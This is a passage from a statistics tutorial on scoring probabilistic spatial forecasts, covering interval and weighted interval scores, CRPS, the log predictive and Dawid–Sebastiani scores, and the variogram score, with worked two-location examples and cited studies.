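| conditional: true quantiles given $X_t$ | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| constant: quantiles of the long-run distribution | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| narrowest: smallest average width with 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The printed scores are about twice what the formula gives. For normal distributions, the expected score of the true 95% interval is 1.19 times its width, so an average width of 4.00 should give a score of about 4.77. The factor of two presumably applies to all three rows, in which case the ranking does not change.

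All three intervals pass a coverage check, and choosing by average width would favor the narrowest. Its coverage, however, varies with the difficulty of the forecast. When the standard deviation of the next value is 0.25, its width is 1.30, where the true quantiles would give 0.98, and it covers about 99% of outcomes. When the standard deviation is 4, its width is 8.8 instead of 15.7, and it covers only 73%. Above a standard deviation of 7.36, it shrinks to a single point. Its average width is small because the extra coverage in calm periods adds little width, while the lower coverage in volatile periods reduces it much more.

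Coverage counts every miss equally, but the interval score penalizes a miss more the farther the outcome lands outside the interval, and misses in volatile periods are large. At a standard deviation of 4, the narrowest interval has an expected score of 30.6, against 18.7 for the true quantiles. At a standard deviation of 0.25, the scores are 1.33 and 1.17. The true quantiles score better in both cases because the propriety argument holds separately for each forecast situation, so trading coverage between situations cannot improve the expected score.

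A score that adds coverage and width into a single number can still favor a poor interval if the penalty for a miss is fixed. *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation* (Casella, Hwang and Robert, 1993) shows that, under such a loss, the classical interval based on Student's t distribution does worse than one that shrinks to the sample mean when the uncertainty is highest. The penalty for width has no upper limit, so with enough uncertainty, giving up on covering the true value produces a lower loss. The interval score removes this incentive because its penalty for a miss grows with the distance between the interval and the true value.

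Spatial forecasts can fail in the same way. Suppose half of the held-out locations lie on a plain, where the correct standard deviation is 0.5, and half in mountains, where it is 1.5. A model that assumes constant variability could issue intervals of ±2.47 everywhere. They would contain 95% of the observations overall, but nearly 100% on the plain and 90% in the mountains. Their expected score is 6.19, against 4.68 for intervals with the right width at each location. Mao and colleagues note that ignoring such variation typically harms prediction intervals more than point predictions. Their conformal method for randomly sampled locations guarantees coverage on average over locations, which is weaker than coverage at each one.

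Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, propose a way to see such faults in the score itself. They split the average interval score into three parts:

$$\text{average score}=\text{uncertainty}-\text{discrimination}+\text{miscalibration}.$$

Uncertainty is the score of one constant interval built from the quantiles of all the observations, so it does not depend on the forecast. To get the other two parts, Allen and colleagues recalibrate the intervals with a regression that keeps their order, so that higher intervals go with higher outcomes. Discrimination is the improvement in score from the constant interval to the recalibrated ones, and miscalibration is the improvement from the original intervals to the recalibrated ones.

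In a simulation that builds on the ideal and climatological forecasters, with 1,000 outcomes and 90% intervals, the ideal forecaster had an interval score of 4.23 and the climatological forecaster 5.92, although their coverage was similar, at 88% and 91%. Two other forecasters had the same coverage, 73%, but different scores. One, whose mean was always one unit too high or too low at random, scored 6.55. The other, which issued the climatological forecast half of the time and otherwise a forecast with the sign of the mean reversed, scored 10.46.

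On 433 test points from a study of Tennessee schools, every method had roughly the right coverage, but most had more miscalibration than discrimination, so they scored worse than a constant interval would have. Allen and colleagues advise using at least about 500 effectively independent observations for this decomposition, which is more than many monitoring networks provide. A simpler check is to compute the coverage separately by region or by interval width.

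### Choosing the level

The choice of $\alpha$ can decide which forecast wins. These are the expected scores in the two-location example at three levels:

| Forecast | 50% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, independent | 2.54 | 4.13 | 4.68 |
| narrow | 2.70 | 6.27 | 8.88 |
| wide | 3.03 | 6.58 | 7.84 |
| shifted | 3.76 | 6.45 | 7.53 |

The correct forecast ranks first at every level because the interval score is proper, but the faulty forecasts rank in opposite orders at 50% and 95%. Halving the standard deviation moves the endpoints of the 95% interval by 0.98 and those of the 50% interval by 0.34, while shifting the mean moves every endpoint by 1. Errors in spread therefore matter more, relative to errors in location, as the level rises.

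*Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) shows the same effect for inflation. Forecasts based on those of the International Monetary Fund scored better than statistical benchmarks at the 50% level, while the benchmarks tended to score better at the 80% level, especially for longer horizons.

The table also shows that scores at different levels are not comparable, since even the correct forecast's score goes from 2.54 to 4.68. *Quantification of predictive uncertainty in hydrological modelling* (2019) adds that the size of the score depends heavily on the data set, and so relies mostly on relative improvements. A score of 7 is hard to interpret without the score of a simple reference forecast on the same observations.

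High levels also need more data. At 95%, a correct forecast misses one observation in 20, and each miss adds about 15 points on average to a width of 3.92. The standard deviation of the score at a single location is 4.5, almost as large as its mean. With 100 held-out locations, the entire penalty would come from about five observations, and one or two more or fewer misses could reverse the ranking of two similar models. At 50%, misses are frequent and small, so the average settles faster, but it contains little information about the tails. Locations with a larger variance also have wider intervals and larger misses, so they can dominate the average.

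The analyst should choose the interval's level to suit the use of the forecast, before looking at the results. An agency that must judge whether a pollutant will stay under a limit has reason to score a high level. If the forecast has no single main use, scoring two levels, such as 50% and 90%, is more informative than scoring one.

Even at a fixed level, the interval with the best score need not have exactly the nominal coverage. In the Pacific Northwest pressure study, Gneiting and Raftery widened the spread of five weather-model runs by a factor $r$ and scored the resulting intervals. The 50% interval scored best at $r=1.56$ but reached 50% coverage only at $r=1.78$. The 90% interval scored best at $r=1.72$ and reached 90% coverage at $r=2.11$.

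The formula explains the gap. At the best $r$, the misses make up a share $\alpha$ of the total when each forecast is weighted by its spread, whereas ordinary coverage weights all forecasts equally. Ordinary coverage at the best $r$ therefore falls below its nominal value if forecasts with a very small spread miss especially often. In some cases in the pressure data, the runs agreed almost perfectly and were wrong. A single factor could not widen those intervals enough without making the others too wide.

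### Equal-tailed and shortest intervals

Central intervals are also called equal-tailed, because they leave the same probability on each side. Some software instead reports the shortest interval that contains 95% of the probability, which Bayesian packages often call the highest-density interval. The two are the same for a normal distribution but differ for a skewed quantity, such as rainfall or pollutant concentration. The interval score suits only the equal-tailed interval.

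An exponential distribution with mean 1 has its highest density at zero. Its shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 2.30, and its equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00. The expected interval score is 4.30 for the shortest interval and 3.97 for the equal-tailed one. A forecaster who knows the true distribution and reports its shortest interval therefore scores worse than one who reports the equal-tailed interval. An analyst comparing two models should compute quantiles for both rather than accept whatever interval each package prints.

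No alternative score exists for shortest intervals under fairly general conditions. Brehmer and Gneiting illustrate the reason with two distributions. Both spread 5% of their probability evenly between 2 and 5. Distribution A spreads the remaining 95% evenly between 0 and 1, and distribution B between 0 and 2. The shortest 95% interval is therefore 0 to 1 for A and 0 to 2 for B. It is also 0 to 2 for any mixture of the two, however small the share of B, because part of the 95% then lies between 1 and 2.

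Suppose some score had its lowest expected value at the shortest interval and nowhere else. Under A, the interval from 0 to 1 would have a strictly lower expected score than the interval from 0 to 2. The expected score under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected scores under its parts, so with a small enough share of B, the interval from 0 to 1 would still have the lower expected score. But the shortest interval of the mixture is 0 to 2, which contradicts the assumption. So no such score exists for a family of distributions that contains A, B and their mixtures.

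Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result to broader families, but leave open the case of distributions with positive density everywhere, such as mixtures of normals. Their result answers a question from *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018), which had called the comparison of intervals with unspecified quantiles "difficult, and perhaps unsolvable". According to *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022), intervals that fix only a midpoint have the same problem. The modal interval, which has a fixed length and is placed where it captures the most probability, does have a proper score, which records whether the outcome fell inside.

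The quantiles of counts, such as the number of disease cases in a district, may not be unique. In an example from Brehmer and Gneiting, a count takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The intervals 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 are then all correct equal-tailed 80% intervals. Their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%, but they all have an expected interval score of 3. A coverage test could therefore reject a perfect forecast, while comparison by interval score remains valid.

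### From one interval to the whole distribution

Since a single level leaves most of the distribution unexamined, forecasters often report several intervals. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe how to combine them in the weighted interval score. For a predictive median $m$ and central intervals at levels $1-\alpha_1,\dots,1-\alpha_K$, it is

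$$\mathrm{WIS}(F,y)=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\Big[\tfrac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}(l_k,u_k;y)\Big].$$

The weight $\alpha_k/2$ cancels the multiplier $2/\alpha_k$, so an observation one unit outside the interval adds the same penalty inside the brackets at every level. Without the weights, the widest intervals would dominate the sum. Any other nonnegative weights would also give a proper score.

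By the identity for the two quantile scores, $\frac{\alpha}{2}\mathrm{IS}_\alpha$ is the sum of the quantile scores at the two endpoints, and $\frac12|y-m|$ is the quantile score at the median. The weighted interval score is therefore twice the average of $2K+1$ quantile scores. As the levels become more numerous and fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, the average approaches an integral:

$$\mathrm{WIS}(F,y)\;\longrightarrow\;2\int_0^1 Q_\tau\big(F^{-1}(\tau),y\big)\,d\tau=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}\big)^2dx ,$$

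where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the forecast and $F^{-1}(\tau)$ its quantile at level $\tau$. The integral on the right is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which Howard and Barnes used for sea level at single stations. It compares the forecast distribution function with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observation. If the forecast is a single number with no spread, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error. Because it uses every quantile, it is strictly proper for the marginal distribution at a location, provided that the distribution has a finite mean.

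The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases and deaths, asked for the median and 11 intervals with levels from 10% to 98%. Some of these levels are closely spaced in the tails, so the resulting weighted interval score gives the tails slightly more weight than the CRPS does. Bracher and colleagues compared 26 influenza models from the 2016–2017 season and found that the two scores agreed almost perfectly. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the weighted interval score the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same 11 levels, along with the interval score at 80%.

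The weighted version still splits into width and penalties for forecasts that were too high or too low. Bracher and colleagues applied this split to two of the influenza models, a seasonal time-series model and one based on kernel density estimates. Their intervals were similarly wide on average, but the time-series model had larger penalties and so a worse score, 0.35 percentage points against 0.25. The kernel density model's 80% intervals contained every observation, and the time-series model's contained 88%. Both models were too cautious, and ranking them by how close their coverage was to 80% would have put the time-series model first despite its worse score.

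In the two-location example, averaging over levels gives an expected CRPS of 0.56 for the correct forecast, 0.61 for the narrow one, 0.66 for the wide one and 0.84 for the shifted one. The three faulty forecasts rank in the same order at the 50% level and in the reverse order at 95%. A good CRPS is therefore no substitute for a score at a high level when extremes are the main concern. The independent forecast again ties with the correct one at 0.56, because every interval in the average comes from a single location.

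## Computing and reading the log predictive score

The interval score and the CRPS evaluate a forecast at one location at a time. The log predictive score can also evaluate the joint distribution. If a forecast $F$ has probability density $f$ and the observation is $y$, the score is

$$\mathrm{LogS}(F,y)=-\log f(y),$$

with the natural logarithm. The higher the density at the observed value, the lower the score. I. J. Good proposed it in 1952, and meteorologists often call it the ignorance score.

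For a normal forecast with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the score is

$$\tfrac12\log 2\pi+\log s+\frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}.$$

At the nearer village on the road, the forecast had mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.93. A reading equal to the mean has a log score of 0.85, a reading of 1.0 scores 0.96, and a reading of 2.47, just above the 95% interval, scores 2.98. The log score varies even inside the interval, where the interval score is constant.

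For several locations, $\mathbf y$ is the vector of all the held-out observations and $f$ is their joint density. The same formula gives a single score for the whole vector.

### Why the score is strictly proper

Suppose the outcomes follow a distribution $G$ with density $g$. The expected score of $F$ exceeds the expected score of $G$ by

$$\mathbb E_g[-\log f(\mathbf y)]-\mathbb E_g[-\log g(\mathbf y)]=\int g(\mathbf y)\log\frac{g(\mathbf y)}{f(\mathbf y)}\,d\mathbf y .$$

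This integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. To show that it is never negative, we can use the inequality $\log x\le x-1$, which is an equality only at $x=1$. Setting $x=f/g$ gives

$$-\int g\log\frac fg\,d\mathbf y\;\ge\;-\int_{g>0} g\Big(\frac fg-1\Big)d\mathbf y=1-\int_{g>0}f\,d\mathbf y\;\ge\;0 .$$

The divergence is zero only if $f=g$ wherever $g$ is positive, which makes the two distributions identical. The score is therefore strictly proper, provided the true distribution has a finite expected score. This holds for any number of locations, so a forecast with the right marginals but the wrong dependence has a higher expected score than the true distribution.

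The expected score of the true distribution is its Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. In the two-location example it is 2.33. Every forecast's expected score includes this amount, and only the excess reflects errors in the forecast.

### The multivariate normal case

For a normal forecast of $d$ locations with mean vector $\boldsymbol\mu$ and covariance matrix $\boldsymbol\Sigma$, the score is

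$$\mathrm{LogS}=\frac d2\log 2\pi+\frac12\log\det\boldsymbol\Sigma+\frac12(\mathbf y-\boldsymbol\mu)^\top\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf y-\boldsymbol\mu).$$

The log-determinant measures how spread out the forecast is. It falls when the standard deviations shrink and when the correlations strengthen, because both confine the forecast to a smaller volume. It does not depend on the observations, so on its own it would reward overconfidence.

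The last term contains the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures the error relative to the forecast's uncertainty. The expected value of this distance is $d$ if the forecast has the right mean and covariance. An overconfident forecast lowers the log-determinant but raises the expected distance by more.

In practice, software computes the Cholesky factorisation $\boldsymbol\Sigma=\mathbf L\mathbf L^\top$ of the covariance matrix, with $\mathbf L$ lower triangular, and solves $\mathbf L\mathbf z=\mathbf y-\boldsymbol\mu$. The log-determinant is twice the sum of the logarithms of the diagonal entries of $\mathbf L$, and the squared distance is the sum of the squared entries of $\mathbf z$.

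The two villages show how the distance depends on the correlation. Suppose exact instruments at both villages read 0.45 above their forecast means. Errors in the same direction are unsurprising because the forecast correlation is 0.80, and the squared distance is 0.25 and the score 1.34. If one reading is instead 0.45 above its forecast mean and the other 0.45 below, the squared distance is 2.27 and the score 2.34.

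These are the expected values for the two-location example. Each score is the sum of the two middle columns and the constant $\log 2\pi=1.84$, apart from rounding.

| Forecast | Half the log-determinant | Half the expected squared distance | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | −0.51 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| independent | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.84 |
| narrow | −1.90 | 4.00 | 3.94 |
| wide | 0.88 | 0.25 | 2.96 |
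| shifted | −0.51 | 1.56 | 2.88 |

The narrow forecast has the lowest log-determinant but the worst score, because its errors are twice as large as its standard deviations imply. The wide forecast's standard deviations are too large, which raises the score much less. Doubling the standard deviations adds 0.64 to the expected score, whereas halving them adds 1.61.

The independent forecast has the same expected squared distance as the correct one, so checking only that the distance averages 2 would not reveal the error. It scores worse because it is spread over a larger area than necessary. Assuming correlation that does not exist worsens the score more. If the two values were independent, a forecast with correlation 0.8 would score 4.10, against 2.84 for the correct forecast.

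### How dependence enters the joint score

The chain rule of probability writes a joint density as a product of conditional densities, so the joint score is a sum:

$$-\log f(y_1,\dots,y_d)=-\log f(y_1)-\log f(y_2\mid y_1)-\dots-\log f(y_d\mid y_1,\dots,y_{d-1}).$$

Each term scores the forecast for one location given the observations at the earlier locations in the list. Reordering the list changes the individual terms but not their total.

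In the two-location example, the correct forecast for location 1 has standard deviation 1 and an expected score of 1.42. Once the value at location 1 is known, the standard deviation at location 2 falls to 0.6 and the expected score there is 0.91, for a total of 2.33. Under the independent forecast, the value at location 1 does not change the forecast for location 2, so each location contributes 1.42.

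The difference of 0.51 equals $-\frac12\log(1-\rho^2)$ for $\rho=0.8$, which is the penalty for treating two values with correlation $\rho$ as independent. The penalty is 0.02 at a correlation of 0.2 and 1.16 at 0.95. The joint log score is therefore most useful for testing dependence when the held-out locations are close together relative to the correlation range.

Many studies instead compute a log score at each location and add or average the results. This sum of marginal scores is a valid proper score, but it contains no information about dependence:

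| Forecast | Location 1 | Location 2 given location 1 | Joint score | Sum of marginal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 1.42 | 0.91 | 2.33 | 2.84 |
| independent | 1.42 | 1.42 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| narrow | 2.23 | 1.71 | 3.94 | 4.45 |
| wide | 1.74 | 1.23 | 2.96 | 3.47 |
| shifted | 1.92 | 0.96 | 2.88 | 3.84 |

The marginal sum gives the correct forecast and the independent forecast the same score. It also ranks the wide forecast ahead of the shifted one, whereas the joint score ranks the shifted forecast slightly ahead. The marginal sum counts a shift of one unit at both locations as two separate errors. The joint score conditions the forecast for location 2 on the value at location 1, which corrects for most of the shift and leaves that forecast off by only 0.2. If the forecast were one unit too high at location 1 and one unit too low at location 2, the marginal sum would still be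 3.84, but the joint score would be 7.33.

*Boosting Distributional Copula Regression* (2022) uses real data to compare two ways of predicting a pair of related quantities: with separate models, or with a copula, a function that joins two marginal distributions into a joint one. On 2,000 test observations, the average joint log score was 2.079 with the copula and 2.228 with the separate models. A study that reports only "the log score" may mean either the joint or the marginal score. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) defines both and uses them in its case study, so readers can see whether a difference comes from the marginals or from the dependence.

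### Changes of units and of scale

A density has units such as probability per degree or per metre, so the log score depends on the units of the data. Multiplying every value by $a>0$ divides the joint density at $d$ locations by $a^d$, which raises the joint score by $d\log a$. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit therefore adds $\log 1.8=0.59$ per location. If the two-location example were in Celsius, this conversion would raise the correct forecast's score from 2.33 to 3.50 and the independent forecast's from 2.84 to 4.01, leaving the difference at 0.51.

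Percentage improvements in the log score are therefore meaningless. The correct forecast beats the independent one by 18% in Celsius and 13% in Fahrenheit. Only differences between scores on the same data stay the same when the units change, though they still depend on the software's convention. *Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling* (2026), for example, defines the score as minus twice the log density, which doubles every difference.

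The same cancellation occurs for any strictly increasing transformation, such as taking logarithms of ozone concentrations, because the score changes by the logarithm of the transformation's slope at the observed value, which is the same for every forecast. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, conclude that the log score, unlike the CRPS and the interval score, does not require a choice of scale.

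The log score also gives the same weight to equal relative errors wherever they occur. Halving the correct standard deviation adds 0.81 to the expected score at a single location, whether that standard deviation is 0.1 or 10. The CRPS instead increases in proportion to the standard deviation. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, point out that in leave-one-out comparisons with irregularly spaced instruments, the CRPS therefore depends mostly on the isolated locations, where uncertainty is large.

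Bolin and Wallin compared the log score and the CRPS on 500 simulated series of 600 values whose volatility changed over time. The log score picked the correct model over models with the wrong spread considerably more often than the CRPS did. But the CRPS gives greater weight to uncertain locations, which is sometimes desirable. Their example is disease counts, where weighting every county equally would give more importance to people in small counties.

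### Parameter uncertainty

Averaging the forecast over the plausible parameter values $\theta$, instead of plugging in a single estimate, gives the density

$$f(\mathbf y)=\int f(\mathbf y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\text{data})\,d\theta .$$

The average is wider than the plug-in density, and it also has heavier tails because it includes some parameter values that give a large variance. The log score is sensitive to both differences.

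For example, suppose a quantity is normal with known mean 0, and the analyst estimates its variance from five readings. If the estimate happens to be 1, the plug-in forecast is a standard normal distribution. Averaging over the uncertainty in the variance, with the usual uninformative prior, gives a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom. A new reading of 0 scores 0.92 under the normal forecast and 0.97 under the t forecast, so the wider forecast is slightly worse. A reading of 3 scores 5.42 under the normal forecast and 4.06 under the t forecast, and a reading of 5 scores 13.42 and 6.34, respectively.

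If the true standard deviation is 1, the expected score over all possible samples of five readings is 1.65 for the plug-in forecast, 1.52 for the t forecast, and 1.42 for a forecaster who knows the variance. Accounting for the uncertainty in the variance removes more than half of the loss from estimating it.

Bayesian software usually returns a sample $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ of plausible parameter values. The analyst should average the densities $f(\mathbf y\mid\theta_m)$ and then take the logarithm. Averaging the individual log scores instead gives a score that is too high, because the logarithm is concave. For a joint score, each density must be the joint density of all the held-out locations. Uncertainty about a shared parameter, such as the overall mean of the field, makes the forecast errors at different locations correlated, and averaging separately at each location discards that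 dependence.

### The link to Bayes factors

The Bayes factor measures how strongly data favour one model over another. If neither model has unknown parameters, it is the ratio of the densities that the two models assign to the data. Its logarithm, which Good called the weight of evidence, is the difference between their joint log scores. In the two-location example, the difference of 0.51 means that the correct forecast gives a typical observed pair about 1.67 times the density that the independent forecast does. For ten independent pairs, the expected total difference is 5.1, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 165.

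If the models have unknown parameters, the Bayes factor uses the integrated likelihood, which averages the density of the data over the prior distribution of the parameters. Gneiting and Raftery describe Philip Dawid's 1984 result that, for ordered data, the integrated likelihood is a product of predictive densities, each for one observation given those before it. This is the chain rule again, starting from a forecast that uses only the prior. An ordinary Bayes factor therefore includes the scores of predictions made with little or no data, which the choice of prior affects most.

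When models are compared on held-out locations, the difference in their joint log scores is also the logarithm of a Bayes factor, with each model's posterior given the fitting data in place of its prior. This holds only if each model averages over its parameters as described above.

Because spatial data have no natural order, Gneiting and Raftery suggest random-fold cross-validation, which predicts each observation from a random subset of the others, ranging in size from none to all of them. Averaged over the possible subsets, the scores add up to the log integrated likelihood, which is not true of leave-one-out scores.

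### The Dawid–Sebastiani score

Many forecasts come with means and covariances but no density. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, introduced earlier for one location, uses only these:

$$\mathrm{DS}(F,\mathbf y)=\log\det\boldsymbol\Sigma_F+(\mathbf y-\boldsymbol\mu_F)^\top\boldsymbol\Sigma_F^{-1}(\mathbf y-\boldsymbol\mu_F).$$

For a normal forecast, the Dawid–Sebastiani score equals twice the log score minus $d\log 2\pi$, so it ranks the five forecasts in the example in the same order as the log score. For any other forecast, it equals twice the log score of a normal distribution with the forecast's mean and covariance, minus the same constant. It is proper for every distribution with a finite, invertible covariance matrix, but any forecast with the right mean and covariance reaches the minimum expected score, even if the rest of the distribution is wrong.

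Suppose rainfall on wet days follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. A normal forecast with the same mean and variance assigns a 16% probability to negative rainfall, yet its expected Dawid–Sebastiani score is 1.00, the same as that of the true distribution. The log score distinguishes the two, with an expected value of 1.42 for the normal forecast and 1.00 for the true distribution.

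The score is popular for ensembles, the collections of draws that weather models produce. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) computes it from the ensemble mean and sample covariance and reports it alongside the energy and variogram scores. But *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) warns that inverting an estimated covariance matrix can fail numerically with too few draws. A sample covariance matrix from 50 draws has rank at most 49, so with 50 or more locations it has no inverse and the score is undefined.

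### Sensitivity to outliers

Under a normal forecast, the log score grows with the square of the error. A reading five standard deviations from the mean scores 12.5 more than a reading at the mean. That one reading adds 0.125 to an average over 100 locations, while two of the best methods in Rambelli and Sigrist's house-price interpolation test differed by 0.002.

Bolin and Wallin show how this can distort a comparison. Model A forecasts two quantities with normal distributions that have means 0 and 5 and standard deviations 0.01 and 0.8. Model B also uses normal distributions, with means 0 and 4.9 and standard deviations 0.1 and 0.85. The observations are 0 and 0.5. Model A's forecast of the first quantity is much sharper and just as accurate, and both models miss the second by more than five standard deviations. But model B has the better average log score, 6.38 against 6.42, because its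 slightly wider forecast of the second quantity reduces the large penalty for the miss. Model B also has the better CRPS.

In the Pacific Northwest pressure study, optimising the log score widened the ensemble spread by a factor of 2.41, the most of any proper score, compared with 1.62 for the CRPS. Only a large factor could keep down the log scores in cases where the five runs agreed and were wrong. Pic and colleagues note that forecasts fitted by minimising the log score may be too wide for this reason.

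One defence of the score is that its penalty depends on the tails of the forecast. Model A's forecast assigned a probability of about one in 50 million to a miss as large as the one on the second quantity, so a high score is reasonable. A forecast with heavier tails is penalized much less for the same miss, as the Student t example showed. For a Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of its centre, the log score grows only linearly with the error, like the CRPS.

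This defence fails if the reading itself is faulty, because the score then penalises the model for a broken instrument. Some analysts drop the highest scores before averaging, which Gneiting and Raftery attribute to Weigend and Shi, but trimming makes the score improper. If the true distribution is standard normal and the analyst discards the highest 5% of scores, the forecaster does best by reporting a standard deviation of 0.87. It is safer to identify faulty readings before scoring, by a rule that does not use the forecasts, and to check whether a few locations determine the result.

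### Zero densities and rounded data

If the forecast density is zero at an observed value, the log score is infinite, and so is the average over all locations. The uniform distribution that nearly matched the standard normal on the 95% interval score has an infinite expected log score, because some outcomes fall outside its range. The infinite penalty is logical because the forecaster declared those outcomes impossible, but the log score cannot rank two forecasts that both make this mistake. The quadratic score, $\int f(x)^2dx-2f(y)$, is also strictly proper and remains finite.

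Rounded data let a forecaster lower the score without improving the forecast. If instruments record temperature to the nearest 0.1 degree, the forecaster can concentrate the density in narrow spikes at multiples of 0.1. Making the spikes ten times narrower lowers the score by 2.30, and this can be repeated without limit. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem appeared in a forecasting competition in 2005. The solution is to score the probability that the forecast assigns to the 0.1-degree interval around each recorded value. Rainfall needs a similar adjustment because many readings are exactly zero. A dry reading can be scored by its forecast probability and a wet one by the density.

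### Dependence on the density at a single point

The log score depends only on the forecast density at the observed value, so it doesn't reflect how far away the rest of the probability lies. Suppose forecast A gives equal weight to normal distributions centred at 0 and 5, and forecast B to normal distributions centred at 0 and 50, all with standard deviation 1. If the observation is 0, both score 1.61, although A's second distribution is much closer to the observation. The CRPS favours A. Atmospheric scientists have argued that a score should take distance into account, while the statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value matters when judging a scientist's conclusions.

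The log score is essentially the only proper score that satisfies Bernardo's principle. Suppose the score is $s(f(\mathbf y))$ for some smooth function $s$. Propriety requires $\int g\,s(f)\,d\mathbf y$ to be lowest at $f=g$ among all densities $f$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that $f$ integrates to 1, the minimum satisfies $g\,s'(g)=\lambda$ at every point. The only functions with $t\,s'(t)$ constant are $s(t)=\lambda\log t+c$, and $\lambda$ must be negative because lower scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel prove the result differently.

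### The cost of large covariance matrices

The running time of the exact joint score grows with $d^3$, so large held-out sets cause the same difficulty as large fitting sets. Vecchia approximations condition each term of the chain rule on only the $m$ nearest observations, which makes the running time proportional to $d\,m^3$. For 10,000 locations and 30 neighbours, this is about 3,700 times less work. *Block Vecchia Approximation for Scalable and Efficient Gaussian Process Computations* (2024) reduces the time further by predicting nearby locations together in blocks, with one set of neighbours per block.

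The choice of neighbours determines whether the result is a joint score. *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Vecchia Approximations of Gaussian Processes* (2022) describes two options. If the neighbours come only from the fitting data, the approximation treats the held-out locations as independent of one another given those data, and the total is a sum of marginal scores. To keep the dependence, the neighbours must also include held-out locations earlier in the list. *Vecchia approximations of Gaussian-process predictions* (2018) gives versions of the approximation for joint distributions that use time and memory linear in the number of observations and predictions.

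An approximate density still integrates to 1, so its log score is valid, but that score evaluates the approximate forecast rather than the exact one. When the data come from a known Gaussian process, the expected difference between the approximate and exact log scores is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. *Scaled Vecchia approximation for fast computer-model emulation* (2020) uses the average difference in simulations to measure how much accuracy each approximation loses. An analyst comparing two models on real data should use the same number of neighbours for both and check that the difference in scores remains stable as that number increases.

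## Computing and reading the variogram score

The joint log predictive score requires a density, which an ensemble of simulated maps does not have. The variogram score needs only the typical difference between each pair of locations under the forecast, which an analyst can calculate from the simulated maps. Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, proposed it because the energy score, the usual choice for ensembles at several locations, has limited ability to detect wrong correlations. In their simulations the new score was clearly better at this. They based it on the variogram, a tool from geostatistics.

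### The variogram

A variogram describes how much two values of a field tend to differ at a given separation. For locations a distance $h$ apart in a field with a constant mean, it is

$$\gamma(h)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(Y(x)-Y(x+h))^2\big].$$

If the covariance depends only on distance, expanding the square gives $\gamma(h)=C(0)-C(h)$. The exponential covariance therefore has the variogram $\sigma^2(1-e^{-h/\phi})$. On the road with the two villages, where the variance $\sigma^2$ is 1 and the length-scale $\phi$ is 10 km, the variogram is 0.18 at 2 km, 0.63 at 10 km and 0.95 at 30 km. It levels off at the variance of the field once locations are too far apart to be correlated. Independent measurement noise raises the variogram by the noise variance at every distance above zero.

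To estimate a variogram, analysts group pairs of readings by separation and take half the average squared difference in each group. The procedure described in SAS's manual *The VARIOGRAM Procedure* also groups pairs by direction, which would reveal the stronger correlation along a prevailing wind. For a Gaussian field, an estimate from $N$ pairs has a variance of about $2\gamma^2/N$, where $\gamma$ is the variogram's value, an approximation that SAS takes from Cressie (1985). With 50 pairs, the standard error is about 20% of $\gamma$. The approximation assumes that the squared differences are uncorrelated, which is usually false for pairs that share a location.

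The variogram uses only differences, so a constant mean cancels and geostatisticians can estimate the variogram without knowing the mean. For the same reason, a score built on differences cannot detect a constant bias in the forecast mean.

### From the variogram to a score

Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, define the variogram of order $p$ as $\frac12\mathbb E|Y_i-Y_j|^p$, so the ordinary variogram has order 2. The variogram score compares the observed value of $|y_i-y_j|^p$ with the value expected under the forecast, for every pair of held-out locations:

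$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F,\mathbf y)=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p-\mathbb E_F|Y_i-Y_j|^p\Big)^2 .$$

The order $p$ is positive, and the analyst chooses the weights $w_{ij}\ge0$. The examples below use weights of 1 and, unless otherwise noted, $p=0.5$.

Many publications sum over all $i$ and $j$, which counts each pair twice and doubles the score. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* counts each pair once, while Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018) use the double sum in the R package they describe in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*. Their example, a forecast of US economic growth over four quarters, scores 7.05 in the package and would score about 3.5 with single counting. The convention does not affect rankings, but an analyst should check it before comparing scores from two studies. With double counting, the total weight on a pair is the sum of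 the weights for $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$. Another R function, *variogram_score_multivariate*, requires these two weights to be equal, according to its manual page.

### Why the score is proper

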